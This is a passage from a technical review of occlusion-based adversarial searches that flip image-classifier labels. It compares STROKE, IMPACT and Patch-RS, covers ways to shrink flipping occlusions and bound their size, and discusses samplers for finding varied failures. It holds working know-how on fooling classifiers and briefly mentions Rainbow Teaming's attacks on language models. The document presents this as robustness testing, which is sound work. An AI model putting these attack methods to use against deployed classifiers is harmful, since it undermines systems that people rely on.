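STROKE had the highest success rate, with about 13 more flipped images than IMPACT. The two needed similar numbers of queries overall, but IMPACT used a third fewer on the images it flipped. IMPACT may not be faster on any given image, though, because STROKE's average includes more of the hard images, and a few searches that take thousands of queries could account for the difference.

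IMPACT took about a hundred times as long as STROKE mainly because each query took longer, about 27 milliseconds compared with 0.3. Nearly all of IMPACT's time therefore went into work other than running the classifier. This difference matters to someone who tests many images on their own computer. But with a remote classifier that takes a tenth of a second per query, STROKE would need about 80 seconds per image and IMPACT about 106.

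The largest problem is the area limit. IMPACT and Patch-RS limit the area on each image, while STROKE limits only the average over the batch. That average includes images whose labels have already flipped, which stop gaining bars. About 21 separate bars of 24 by 2 pixels cover 2% of an image. If half the images flip after five bars each, each of the others can reach 37 bars, or 3.5% of its area, before the average reaches 2%.

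The 2% limit may never have applied on VGG16. STROKE flipped every image there with a mean of 176 queries at that setting. At 25 queries per bar, that is seven or eight bars, which cover less than 1% of the image. If the 500 images formed a single batch, the average area covered never reached 2%, so the hardest images could keep gaining bars until they flipped or reached the algorithm's separate cap on the number of bars. An image with 100 bars could have had almost 10% of its area covered. Still, a typical flip on VGG16 needed much less than 2%.

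An easy fix is to record the occluded area of each image and count a flip as a success only if that area is within the limit. The 98.4% is a success rate at an average area of about 2%, so the rate under a strict limit could be lower.

Gupta and colleagues also have a larger table that covers more networks and settings, but its results for IMPACT and Patch-RS come from the IMPACT paper. On ViT-B/16 at 2%, STROKE flipped 95.2% of images with a mean of 1,131 queries. The published figures are 95.0% and 1,157 for IMPACT, a difference of one image in 500, and 91.8% and 1,524 for Patch-RS. When Gupta and colleagues ran Patch-RS on this network themselves, it flipped 94.3% of images with a mean of 2,915 queries. This reduces STROKE's lead over Patch-RS in success rate from 3.4 percentage points to 0.9, but makes its advantage in queries much larger. Gupta and colleagues call the two sets of results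 broadly consistent, but the mean number of queries for Patch-RS nearly doubled, which shows how much such figures depend on the details of the test.

At a nominal 1%, STROKE's lead on ViT-B/16 is much wider. It flipped 95.8% of images, compared with a published 88.4% for IMPACT and 82.1% for Patch-RS in the new run. STROKE's success rate was slightly higher at 1% than at 2%, which is not normally expected. The difference may be chance, or it may come from the bars, which are one pixel wide at 1% and two pixels wide at 2%.

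For targeted flips on ResNet-50, IMPACT had a published success rate of 57.8% at 2%, compared with 43.0% for STROKE. Irregular patches with optimised texture can probably imitate a chosen class better than plain bars.

### Using a search as a robustness test

A developer can use these searches to look for weaknesses before relying on a classifier. Each flip they find is a failure, and the success rate is a lower bound on the share of images that have a flip in the search space. The test is most useful for comparing two classifiers, as long as the search, fill, area limit and query limit are the same for both.

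Adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep its label when an attacker changes every pixel slightly, hasn't protected networks against occlusions in such tests. Gupta and colleagues tested two ResNet-50 networks trained this way. Their bars flipped every image, with means of 381 and 243 queries, compared with 796 for the ordinary network. Yang and colleagues' reinforcement-learning agent needed to cover only 0.5% of the image with coloured rectangles to fool a larger network built to resist slight changes, compared with 5.4% for ordinary ResNet-50. Learning to ignore slight changes across the whole image may not help a network when a few pixels change a lot.

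A defence designed for patches did better. With PatchGuard, which limits the influence of any small region, STROKE's success rate fell to 55.2% and the mean number of queries rose to 4,817. PatchGuard ran on a different network, BagNet17, which may explain some of the difference. The remaining 44.8% of images may still have flips that the search missed.

### What the two measures leave out

The mean number of queries depends heavily on the query limit. In the tests by Croce and colleagues, Patch-RS had a mean of 2,808 queries on ResNet-50 but a median of 438. Failed searches, each counted as the limit of 10,000 queries, contributed about 2,050 to that mean. With a limit of 20,000, the same failures could contribute twice as much. A curve of success rate against number of queries avoids this problem, and both Croce and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues provide such curves for some tests.

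A search that follows the scores can find a flip with few queries even when flips are rare. If a search instead draws occlusions independently and a share p of them flip the label, it needs 1/p draws on average to find the first flip. The query count of a score-following search isn't tied to p so simply. Such a search may quickly reach a tiny group of flips if the confidence falls steadily along the way, and take longer to reach a much larger group if the confidence doesn't fall beforehand.

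A successful search also returns only one flip. It may include bars that no longer contribute, so shrinking it is a separate task. Restarting with a different random seed may find another failure mode or the same one, and the success rate would be the same either way.

The flip may also depend on exact pixel values. Gupta and colleagues photographed their altered images with a phone from 20 centimetres away and ran ResNet-50 on the photographs. The success rate of one search fell from 99% on the digital images to 46% on the photographs, while IMPACT's fell from 85% to 52%. Two searches can therefore rank differently on photographs than on digital images.

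Finally, the success rate doesn't show how many flips the search missed. One could measure this in a space small enough to check completely, such as the 30,625 positions of a single 50-pixel square. If exhaustive checking finds a flip on 200 images and the search finds one on 150 of them, the search has missed a quarter of the images that can be flipped. None of the comparisons above includes such a test, so their success rates don't separate the share of images that can be flipped from the share of those that the search flips.

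## How small can a flipping occlusion be?

Once a search has found an occlusion that flips the label, uncovering the parts that aren't needed for the flip usually takes few queries and produces a minimal flipping occlusion, or close to one. Finding the smallest flipping occlusion in the whole search space is much harder.

### Minimal and smallest

Suppose a photograph of a dog has four equal regions: face, back, legs and tail. The label stays "dog" if the face and at least one other region are visible, and flips otherwise. Covering only the face flips the label, and so does covering the back, legs and tail together. In both cases, uncovering any covered region restores the label "dog". Both occlusions are minimal, but one covers 25% of the image and the other covers 75%.

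Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, call a minimal set "subset-minimal" and a smallest one "cardinally minimal". They prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a label-changing set within any fixed factor of the smallest size for every neural network and image. This holds even when the replacement values come from a single data point, which seems to correspond to one fixed fill.

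The theorem is a worst-case result about sets that can contain any combination of pixels. If the occlusion must be a single rectangle, checking every rectangle will still find the smallest one that flips the label.

### Greedy shrinking

The simplest way to reduce an occlusion is to uncover it piece by piece:

1. Start with an occlusion that flips the label and divide it into pieces, such as bars, small squares or single pixels.
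2. Uncover one piece and run the classifier.
3. If the label is still flipped, leave the piece uncovered. Otherwise, cover it again.
4. Do the same for every other piece, and repeat the whole pass until a pass changes nothing.

For an occlusion of 20 bars, each pass takes at most 20 queries, whereas *STROKE* takes 796 on average to find a flip on ResNet-50.

The size of the final occlusion depends on the order in which the algorithm uncovers regions. If the whole dog is covered and the algorithm uncovers the face first, the label stays flipped because no other region is visible. Uncovering any other region would then restore the label, so the algorithm stops with 75% of the image covered. If it starts with any other region, it ends with only the face covered. A random order therefore gives the larger occlusion one time in four, and restarting with other orders soon finds the smaller one.

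Ranking the pieces can also help. *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) defines a pixel's "responsibility" as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pixels that must be covered before covering this one changes the label. Covering those other pixels, or any subset of them, must not change the label alone. If we apply this definition to regions, the dog's face has a responsibility of 1 and each of the other regions has 1/3. Uncovering the least responsible regions first leaves only the face covered. Exact responsibilities are as hard to compute as the explanations themselves, so Chockler and colleagues estimate them by dividing the image into four parts and subdividing the parts that matter.

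Bassan and colleagues choose the removal order as they go. In each round they test every remaining piece and remove the one whose removal does the least damage, which takes up to 210 queries for 20 bars. Their printed pseudocode stops too early, as soon as any one piece is indispensable. On the image with regions A, B, C and D, it would return ABCD unchanged, since uncovering C restores the label. The correct rule, given in their text, is to continue until no single piece can be removed.

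A greedy method does find the smallest set for an additive model, in which each feature contributes separately to the score. *Additive Models Explained* (2025) proves that it is enough to change the features one at a time, starting with the one that could lower the score most, until the label flips. No other set of the same size can lower the score further. This guarantee doesn't carry over to image classifiers, which aren't additive. Even in an additive model, if the pieces differ in area, finding the least area is a knapsack problem, and choosing features in this order may not solve it.

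Removing pieces one at a time isn't enough to show that a result is minimal. Kelly and Chockler prove that deciding whether a label-changing set of pixels is minimal is co-NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works. With only a few pieces, one can try every combination. Twenty bars have about a million smaller combinations, which take under two minutes to test at 10,000 queries a second, but forty bars would take three and a half years at the same rate.

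### Annealing on area

Greedy shrinking can't get from the dog's back, legs and tail to its face, because it would have to cover more of the image first. Simulated annealing sometimes allows this. It is a Metropolis walk over flipping occlusions that always accepts a smaller area and accepts an increase of ΔO pixels with probability

exp(−ΔO/T).

The temperature T starts high and falls gradually. On a 224 by 224 image, covering the dog's face adds 12,544 pixels, a step the walk accepts 29% of the time at T = 10,000 but only 0.2% at T = 2,000. Once it has covered the face, it can uncover the other three regions one by one. At very low temperatures, the walk behaves like greedy shrinking.

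If the walk can get from any flipping occlusion to any other, cooling it slowly enough finds the smallest one with a probability that approaches 1. The required schedule is far too slow to use, so in practice people run the walk several times and keep the smallest flipping occlusion they find. The walk can also cross between unconnected groups of flipping occlusions if it is allowed to visit occlusions that don't flip the label, with a penalty based on how far ahead the original label is.

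### Optimising a soft mask

A program with access to the network's gradient can adjust the whole mask at once. Researchers who use this method to explain classifiers often look for a smallest deletion region, which *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) defines as the smallest region one must delete to change the model's output.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, let each mask value M vary between 0 (visible) and 1 (covered) and use gradient descent to minimise

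λ · (sum of M) + f_c(x′),

where f_c(x′) is the probability of the original label and λ sets the price of covering more. Their usual fill is a strong blur.

The first masks exploited quirks of the network instead of hiding the object. One added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another added sharp-edged shapes to the sky but didn't cover the pole it should have hidden. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse mask of 28 by 28 cells, penalised abrupt changes between neighbouring cells and shifted the image slightly at random during optimisation. These changes make the masks easier to interpret but exclude some very small occlusions that flip the label.

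The formula favors a lower probability and has no term for a flip. With their setting of λ = 0.0001, the penalty for covering all 784 cells is only 0.078. Ignoring the smoothness penalty, the method will cover another cell whenever that lowers the probability by more than 0.0001, even if the label has already flipped. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) describes a variant that stops when the probability reaches random chance, which is 0.1% with 1,000 classes and again much lower than most flips require.

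Fong and Vedaldi tested how small their regions were by drawing boxes around them, blurring the contents and measuring how far the probability fell. On average, their boxes were smaller than those from other explanation methods for the same fall. They didn't compare their boxes with the smallest box that causes the same fall. Trying all 11,025 boxes on a 16-pixel grid would take about a second per image and show how much smaller the boxes could be.

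Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, avoid trading off area against effect by fixing the area and finding the mask of that size with the greatest effect. They repeat this for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. To enforce the area, they sort the mask's values and penalise any difference from a list with the right number of zeros and ones. Most of their masks show what to preserve, but the same method can also be used to find what to delete. For a photograph of a porcupine, blurring the most important 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring the whole image.

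They state that no mask smaller than the selected one can have the required effect, but their search doesn't establish this. Gradient descent can miss the best mask at a given area, and the program tries only six areas. If it succeeds at 10% and fails at 5%, a mask covering 7%, or even 3%, might still work.

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, replaced the blur with content from a generative model. Their program learns a separate probability of covering each pixel. At each step it draws a batch of masks, fills the covered parts with plausible content and adjusts the probabilities, which takes about a minute per image. They compared the smallest region to delete with the smallest region that supports the label on its own. The deletion regions contained more artefacts, probably because raising any of the 999 other classes is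 enough to lower the original one, so they used supporting regions for their remaining experiments. (Anyone implementing this should note that the size penalties in the two printed formulas appear to be swapped.)

One can round a soft mask's values to 0 or 1, check that the label flips, and then shrink the mask while keeping the label flipped. The final mask's area is an upper bound on the size of the smallest flipping occlusion. None of these methods gives a lower bound.

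### Lower bounds from sufficient regions

Research on formal explanations can provide lower bounds. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one member of each. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues prove in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) that the minimal label-changing sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient sets, and vice versa. Their proof builds on Raymond Reiter's work from the 1980s on diagnosing faults.

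For the image with regions A to D, the minimal sufficient sets are {C} and {A, B}. A set that hits both must contain C and either A or B, so the minimal hitting sets are {A, C} and {B, C}, which are the two minimal flips. Conversely, a set that hits both flips must contain either C or both A and B, so the minimal hitting sets of the flips are the minimal sufficient sets.

An occlusion can't flip the label if it leaves a whole sufficient set visible, so an occlusion that flips the label must cover part of every sufficient set. When an occlusion does this, what remains visible isn't sufficient, and the label can change.

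This leads to a search that can prove it has found the smallest flip:

1. Keep a list of the sufficient sets found so far, starting with none.
2. Find the smallest set of pieces that hits everything on the list.
3. If covering those pieces can change the label, stop. No smaller set can do so.
4. Otherwise, the visible part is sufficient. Shrink it to a minimal sufficient set, add it to the list and return to step 2.

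In the four-region image, the search starts by covering nothing. The label stays the same, and shrinking the visible part might give {C}. Covering C also leaves the label unchanged, and shrinking the visible part now gives {A, B}. The smallest sets that hit both are {A, C} and {B, C}, and covering either one flips the label. Finding the smallest hitting set is NP-complete, so the search becomes slow when the list of sets is long.

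*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) uses the same relationship to bound the size of the smallest sufficient set. One thread shrinks a sufficient set to get an upper bound, while another searches for single features and pairs that can change the label and uses them to get a lower bound. If the result has 7 features and the lower bound is 5, the result is at most 1.4 times the smallest possible size. To bound the smallest flip instead, one would shrink a flipping set for the upper bound and use sufficient sets for the lower bound. In the example, C is sufficient alone and A and B are sufficient together, so every flip must occlude C and at least one of A and B. The smallest flip therefore has at least two regions, and occluding A and C achieves that.

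These bounds require proof that a region keeps the label whatever the other pixels contain. Bassan and Katz get this proof from a verifier, and tested their method on networks that classify digits and clothing. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) shows that the duality also holds when changes must stay within a chosen distance of the original image. Huang and Marques-Silva can therefore use any tool that finds adversarial examples within that distance, provided it can also prove that none exist.

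### When covering more restores the label

The duality depends on covered pixels being free to take any value, including their original one. Adding pixels to a label-changing set then can't undo the change, because the extra pixels can keep their original values. An occluding black box turns every pixel it covers black, so enlarging it could undo the change.

In Kelly and Chockler's ladybug photograph, adding 10 or 20 pixels (the paper gives both numbers) to a sufficient region changed the label to "eft". Masking everything except that region and the extra pixels therefore flips the label without covering any of the sufficient region, which is impossible according to the duality.

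An invented image with regions A, B and C shows the effect on a search.

| Covered regions | Label |
|---|---|
| None, B, C, AB, AC or BC | Stays the same |
| A or ABC | Flips |

Greedy shrinking starts with ABC covered and tries uncovering each region in turn. The original label returns each time, so the search stops with the whole image covered, although covering A alone would flip the label. Because each region is sufficient for the original label when the other two are covered, the duality would give a lower bound of three regions, but the correct answer is one.

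Removing two regions at a time would find A. For an occlusion of 20 bars, testing every pair takes 190 more queries and may still miss flips that appear only after removing three or more bars. One could also easily measure how often covering more of the image restores the original label by enlarging known flipping occlusions at random.

Random fills don't solve the problem. If an occlusion counts as a flip when the label changes for at least half of all random fills, covering more pixels can lower that share. *Efficient Explanations With Relevant Sets* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using the probability that a whole input drawn at random both matches the visible part and gets another label. Covering more can only raise that probability, and a version of the duality holds again. The paper applies the idea to decision trees. The idea works poorly for small occlusions,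 which leave most pixels visible, because a random black-and-white image has a probability below 10⁻³⁰ of matching even 100 visible pixels.

The guarantees are stronger when label changes are averaged over images. Bassan and colleagues consider one set of features that applies to every input, like the pixels that a speck of dirt on a lens covers in every photograph. They prove that enlarging the set never lowers the average rate of label changes if the replacement values come from the same distribution as the inputs, so greedy shrinking always reaches a minimal set. If the features are also independent, adding them greedily gives a set larger than the smallest by a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. Neither assumption fits dirt on a lens, because dirt doesn't look like part of another photograph and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

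### The sizes found so far

The experiments in earlier sections give some upper bounds for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The table shows how strongly these bounds depend on the type of occlusion.

| Occlusion | Occluded area | Images flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 50 scattered pixels in extreme colours | 0.1% | 94.6% |
| 150 scattered pixels in extreme colours | 0.3% | 100% |
| Short coloured bars | 2%, nominal average | 98.4% |
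| Three coloured rectangles | 5.4%, average | 100% |
| Three grey rectangles | 6.6%, average | 100% |

The studies used different test images, and none of them shrank its flips afterwards, so smaller ones probably exist in every row.

Recent work on explanations mostly does not measure the smallest flipping occlusion. Kelly and Chockler used ReX, a tool that builds sufficient regions by adding pixels in order of estimated responsibility. Across three networks and three datasets, these regions covered about 4% of the image on average. With pixel rankings from another tool, LIME, the average was 14%. Neither figure is the size of a smallest flipping occlusion, or even of a smallest sufficient region. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) notes that ReX's regions are only approximately minimal.

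Kelly and Chockler also report "1-complete" regions, which averaged about 53% of the image. When shown alone, such a region must give the original label with the original confidence, and removing it must change the label. By this definition, its size is a very loose upper bound on the size of the smallest flipping occlusion. Their algorithm also adds pixels to match the confidence without checking again that removing the region still changes the label.

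Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, search for small changes more directly. They take a scan that the classifier labels healthy and shift the pixel values in a small rectangle towards those that supported a diagnosis of disease in a similar scan. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle from a list. This finds the smallest rectangle on the list that changes the label at that location with those values, but a smaller one elsewhere could still work. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for minimal sets of concepts whose erasure changes a prediction. These sets have no area, so their size can't be compared with an occlusion's.

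Exhaustive search can find the smallest single black rectangle that flips the label. Testing every rectangle that covers up to 2% of a 224 by 224 image takes about four hours at 10,000 queries a second. If the search goes from the smallest area to the largest, the first rectangle that flips the label is the smallest. If none of them does, any rectangle that flips the label must cover more than 2% of the image.

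Exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical for scattered pixels. With eight possible colours, trying every pixel on its own takes 40 seconds, but trying every pair takes 93 days. Those 93 days, spent on one image, could prove only that a flip needs at least three pixels, while random search usually finds a flip with 50. Verifiers such as OccRob and FocusBranch can prove stronger lower bounds without trying every case, but only on much smaller networks and images.

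## Do searches find different failures or the same one repeatedly?

Success rates don't show whether a second run on the same image would find a new failure. Most of the other published evidence is indirect because it comes from searches for several regions in one image that are each sufficient to keep the label, rather than for occlusions that change it.

### What makes two flips different?

In an invented example, a photograph of a bird is divided into a grid of 49 patches. Ten patches show the head and ten others show a wing. The classifier keeps its label if the whole head or the whole wing is visible, and changes it otherwise. A minimal label-changing occlusion therefore covers one head patch and one wing patch, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 such occlusions. Two of the head patches show the beak. Occlusions that cover a beak patch change the label to "crow", and the others change it to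 "kite".

| Two flips count as different if they | Most minimal flips that all differ from each other |
|---|---|
| cover different patches | 100 |
| have no patch in common | 10 |
| lead to different labels | 2 |
| cover different object parts | 1 |

Even the last count depends on the list of parts, since it rises to two if the beak is listed separately from the rest of the head.

A common measure of overlap is the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two occlusions' sizes. It is 1 for identical occlusions and 0 for occlusions that share no pixels. It works badly for thin shapes, because two 2-pixel-wide bars lying side by side have a Dice coefficient of 0 even though they hide almost the same thing. The Hausdorff distance works better here. It is the farthest that any pixel of either occlusion lies from the nearest pixel of the other, and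 for the two bars it is only 2 pixels. But a single stray pixel can raise the distance between otherwise identical occlusions from 0 to 100.

*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* uses the Dice coefficient and Hausdorff distance to compare the sufficient regions of 15 classifiers. On a photograph of a seashell, the regions of two networks had a Dice coefficient of 0 and a Hausdorff distance of about 156, so they were in different places.

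Comparing failures requires first removing the parts of each occlusion that aren't needed to flip the label. Suppose two runs of *STROKE* each end with 20 separate bars, and the same five bars cause the flip in both. If the other 15 bars are in different places, the Dice coefficient is only 0.25, even though the two runs found the same failure.

Comparing object parts avoids some of these problems but requires a labelled map of each image. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, make these maps from a small number of annotated photographs. They divide a new image into segments, find a similar-looking annotated image, and match segments between the two using a network's internal features. Each segment takes the name of the matching part, so a sufficient region becomes a list such as "head, wing, beak". On average across 158 ImageNet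 classes, 84% of segments got the right name. If errors were independent, a list of three names would be entirely correct about 60% of the time. The same maps could name the parts covered by an occlusion that changes the label, but Rathore and Tadepalli used them only for regions that keep the label.

The new label is the easiest difference to record. Kelly and Chockler covered the regions that their classifiers needed and recorded how the rest of each image was classified. A colobus monkey became a guenon, another monkey, and a washbasin became a toilet seat. They also measured the distance between the old and new labels in ImageNet's class hierarchy. It was usually modest, with a maximum of 24 steps. A tester could use this hierarchy to count flips to closely related classes as one failure. Without such grouping, the count may be too high, because moving an occlusion slightly can change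 which of two nearly tied classes ranks first.

### How many separate regions can keep the label?

Shitole and colleagues divided each of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set into a 7 by 7 grid and searched for minimal groups of patches that keep 90% of VGGNet's confidence.

Their main method, beam search, works on several groups at once:

1. An attention map, which estimates how much each patch matters, ranks the 49 patches. The search starts with the w highest-ranked patches, each as a group of its own.
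2. It extends each group in 15 ways, by adding each of the 15 highest-ranked patches that the group doesn't yet contain.
3. It runs the classifier on all these larger groups and keeps the w with the highest confidence.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups reach the 90% threshold.

About 80% of the images had a sufficient region of at most 10 patches, or 20% of the image. Regions of that size taken from two standard heatmap methods were sufficient for only about half of the images. The next table gives the mean number of different regions per image.

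| Search | No patch in common | At most one patch in common |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of the ten highest-ranked patches | 1.56 | 3.16 |
| Beam search, w = 3 | 1.72 | 4.18 |
| Beam search, w = 15 | 1.87 | 4.51 |

Allowing two regions to share a single patch more than doubles the count. Widening the beam from 3 to 15 raises it by less than 10% but increases the time per image from 11 to 28 seconds.

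These averages conflict with another table in the same paper. In the first table, the most common number of non-overlapping regions was two for the widest beam. In the second, 79% of images had exactly one, and the percentages suggest an average of about 1.2 unless a few images had a very large number of regions. It is therefore unclear from the paper whether most images have several separate sufficient regions or only about a fifth do.

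Seeing several regions helped people predict the effect of occlusions. Shitole and colleagues arranged up to three regions per image in a diagram, the "structured attention graph", which shows how the classifier's confidence falls as patches are covered. Sixty students saw pairs of partly covered images and guessed which would get the higher confidence. They answered an average of 8.6 out of 10 questions correctly with the diagrams, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 with the two kinds of heatmap, which is hardly better than chance.

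In *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023), Chockler, Kelly and Kroening object that a region can keep 90% of a label's confidence and still have a different top label. When they ran the structured attention graph software on ResNet-50, this happened for about 6% of the ImageNet regions they checked. When they lowered the confidence threshold to 1%, only 2% of the regions still had the original top label.

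Their own tool, MultEX, requires the top label to stay the same and isn't restricted to a grid. The counts below are for the same 3,923 ImageNet images, with no overlap allowed.

| Tool and rule | Images with at least two regions | Mean number of regions |
|---|---|---|
| Structured attention graphs, 90% of the confidence | 30% | 1.5 |
| MultEX, same top label and 90% of the confidence | 48% | 1.7 |
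| MultEX, same top label only | 92% | 3.4 |

About half of these images have at least two separate regions that keep the label and nearly all the confidence, and nearly all have two if the regions only need to keep the label. The choice of rule affects these results more than the choice of tool.

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, used the 7 by 7 grid again but counted every minimal region the search found, however much the regions overlapped. They found an average of 6.9 regions for VGG19. They also used a blurred fill and a beam of width 5, so overlap isn't the only reason this figure is higher.

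They found that networks respond differently to missing patches. Older convolutional networks tend to be "disjunctive": they can use any of several small groups of patches, but lose confidence quickly when part of a group disappears. Many transformers are more "compositional", adding up evidence from many patches. The transformer Swin-T kept at least half its original confidence on an average of 7,268 smaller groups taken from the sufficient regions, compared with 330 for VGG19. To change the label, an occlusion probably has to damage several places slightly on a disjunctive network and remove more evidence overall on a compositional one.

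### What separate regions mean for flips

If covered pixels can take any value, as the hitting-set duality assumes, an occlusion that changes the label must cover part of every sufficient region, so if two of these regions share no pixels, it must reach both. Kelly and Chockler prove a version of this for any classifier, but only for regions that keep the label however much of the rest is hidden. Shitole and colleagues tested each region with everything else hidden. For regions tested only that way, the result also requires that once a region produces the original label, uncovering more of the image never changes it. Real classifiers sometimes violate this condition.

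Even on a classifier that follows the rule, the effect of the 90% threshold depends on the original confidence. If the original confidence is above 56%, a region that keeps 90% of it leaves the label with more than half of the probability, so no other label can overtake it. If the original confidence is 40%, the region may keep only 36%, and another label could have more.

If flipping a label requires covering parts of separate regions, the occlusion must spread out, but its total area can still be small. If two regions are 100 pixels apart, a single rectangle must be at least that long to touch both. A strip of 100 by 2 pixels covers only 0.4% of a 224 by 224 image. Two small occlusions, one on each region, can also flip the label. This may be one reason why scattered pixels and short bars flip labels at smaller areas than three plain rectangles do, although their colours matter too.

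One can also build a flip from sufficient regions. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) find one such region, mask it and search the rest of the image for another. To find each region, they mask the patches one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal lowers the score least, until everything is masked. Then they restore patches in reverse order until the score is high enough again. On a 7 by 7 grid, the first region would take about 1,225 queries. They stop searching for regions when the unmasked part of the image no longer supports the original decision.

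Covering all the regions found this way must therefore change the decision, even on a classifier where covering more can restore the label. If the score is the original label's lead over its best rival and the threshold is zero, changing the decision means flipping the label. The covered area may be much larger than necessary. In the image with regions A to D, the method would find C and then A and B together, or A and B together and then C. Covering all three flips the label but hides 75% of the image, while covering only A and C flips it and hides 50%.

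### Restarts and bans

Listing every minimal flip is usually infeasible. Chockler and colleagues show that an image with n pieces can have as many minimal sufficient regions as there are ways to choose half of the pieces, which is about 6 × 10¹³ for 49 patches. The same limit applies to minimal flips, because no minimal flip contains another. A search has to look for a varied selection instead.

The simplest way to look for different failures is to run the search again from another random start. MultEX does this for sufficient regions, which are parts of an image that get the original label on their own. It places a circular "searchlight" at random and reveals only the pixels inside. If the classifier doesn't give the original label, MultEX enlarges the circle several times, then moves it towards pixels that seem more important. Once the label returns, it removes pixels that aren't needed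 to keep it. By default it looks for ten regions, then discards some until no remaining pair overlaps more than the user allows.

In a photograph of a tennis player, a search for several regions found three that ResNet-50 labelled "racket". Two included part of the racket. The third showed part of the player's shorts and received slightly higher confidence than the others. A search for only one region could easily have returned part of the racket and missed this mistake.

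Restarts work poorly when one failure mode is much easier to find than the rest. If a search ends in the same mode 90% of the time, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of finding another. That many runs is practical for fast searches. Twenty runs of *STROKE* on ResNet-50 would take about 16,000 queries per image, and shrinking and comparing the occlusions they find would show how often the search finds the same failure.

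A search can also avoid occlusions it has already found. Carter and colleagues' method bans every pixel of the earlier regions, which is too strict for finding flips. After finding AC in the four-region image, a search that can't use A or C will find nothing, because every flip covers C. If the search bans only A, it will find BC. Penalizing overlap would also work, as long as the penalty is small enough that BC still scores better than an occlusion that doesn't flip the label.

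Filtering for overlap after the search is less useful, because it removes near-duplicates but can't add a failure mode that the search never found. Shitole and colleagues filter this way, selecting regions one at a time and always adding the one whose largest overlap with any region already chosen is smallest.

### Several chains and tempering

Markov chains started from different points can settle in different failure modes. Dawson and Fan tested this on simulated robots, drones and power grids, comparing the chains with gradient descent using the same number of candidates and the same total budget. In the drone and power-grid tests, the gradient descent results wrongly suggested that the improved designs had no failures left, while 100,000 random test cases revealed many. The chains predicted the worst cases accurately.

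This comparison supports using chains, but it measures the severity of the predicted failures, not their variety directly. A method could predict the worst severity correctly from a single failure mode. If chains never leave their first mode, the share of chains in each mode depends on where they started, so it isn't a reliable estimate of how common that mode is.

Tempering makes it easier to leave a mode by flattening the target. If the target is π(θ)t(θ), where π is the prior and t favours flips, a tempered chain uses

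π(θ) × t(θ)^λ, with λ between 0 and 1.

The chain samples from the prior alone at λ = 0 and from its full target at λ = 1. With the *Bayes-TrEx* target, a chain at λ = 0.1 accepts a move that lowers the classifier's confidence in the rival label from 0.9 to 0.7 one time in five, compared with once in nine million at λ = 1.

Dawson and Fan raise λ gradually over the run, so all their chains start out exploring and later settle down. They found that this wasn't always necessary. In parallel tempering, chains with different values of λ run side by side and sometimes swap their current occlusions. Chains i and j accept a swap with probability

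[t(θ_j) / t(θ_i)]^(λ_i − λ_j), or 1 if this is larger.

A chain with a low λ can cross between modes and then swap its occlusion with that of the main chain, at λ = 1. The values of λ must be fairly close together for swaps to succeed often. If the rival's confidence is 0.9 in the main chain and 0.8 in the other, a swap succeeds 30% of the time when the other chain has λ = 0.8, but only 0.5% of the time when it has λ = 0.1. The method therefore needs several chains, each with its own queries. Apparently nobody has published a test of swapping chains on occlusions.

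Flattening t doesn't help if the prior creates the barrier. In the four-region image, the preference for small occlusions keeps a chain from moving from AC to BC. If the prior gives each covered region a weight of 0.1, raising the prior to the power 0.3 increases the chance of the necessary first step, covering B, from 2.5% to 12.5%.

### Archives of different flips

An archive stores many flips at once and compares each one only with similar flips. *Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020) describes MAP-Elites, the best-known method. The user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm copies a solution from the grid, changes the copy slightly and finds the cell that matches the changed copy's features. It stores the copy there if the cell is empty or if the copy is better than the solution already in it.

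For occlusions, the features could be the horizontal and vertical position of the centre, each divided into seven ranges to give 49 cells. Within each cell, occlusions that change the label would rank above those that don't. Among those that change it, smaller ones would rank higher, and among the rest, those closest to changing it would. A small box over the muzzle then couldn't replace a larger one over the ear, because the two would be in different cells. A small change to a label-changing occlusion in one cell can also produce the first one in a neighbouring cell, so the search can use known failures to find others.

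*Rainbow Teaming* (2024) used MAP-Elites to find hundreds of effective attacks on language models, but that is weak evidence of how well it would work on images. The number of filled cells depends on the grid, since one large failure mode can fill several neighbouring cells and two different ones can fall in the same cell. If position were the only feature, an occlusion that changes the label to "crow" and another at the same place that changes it to "kite" would count as one failure, and the archive would keep only the smaller occlusion.

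## How can one tell whether a sampler has converged?

A Markov chain has converged once its samples follow the target distribution regardless of where it started. It then keeps moving, visiting large and small occlusions in the proportions that the target gives them. This differs from a flat success curve in a search, which means only that extra queries are finding few new flips.

The total variation distance measures how far a chain still is from its target:

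½ Σ |P_n(θ) − T(θ)|,

where P_n(θ) is the probability that the chain is at occlusion θ after n steps, T(θ) is the target probability, and the sum runs over all occlusions. Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, describes a strict rule that discards every step until this distance is below 0.01. For most chains nobody can compute the distance, so people look for signs of trouble in the samples instead. These signs can expose a chain that hasn't converged, but they can't prove that a chain has.

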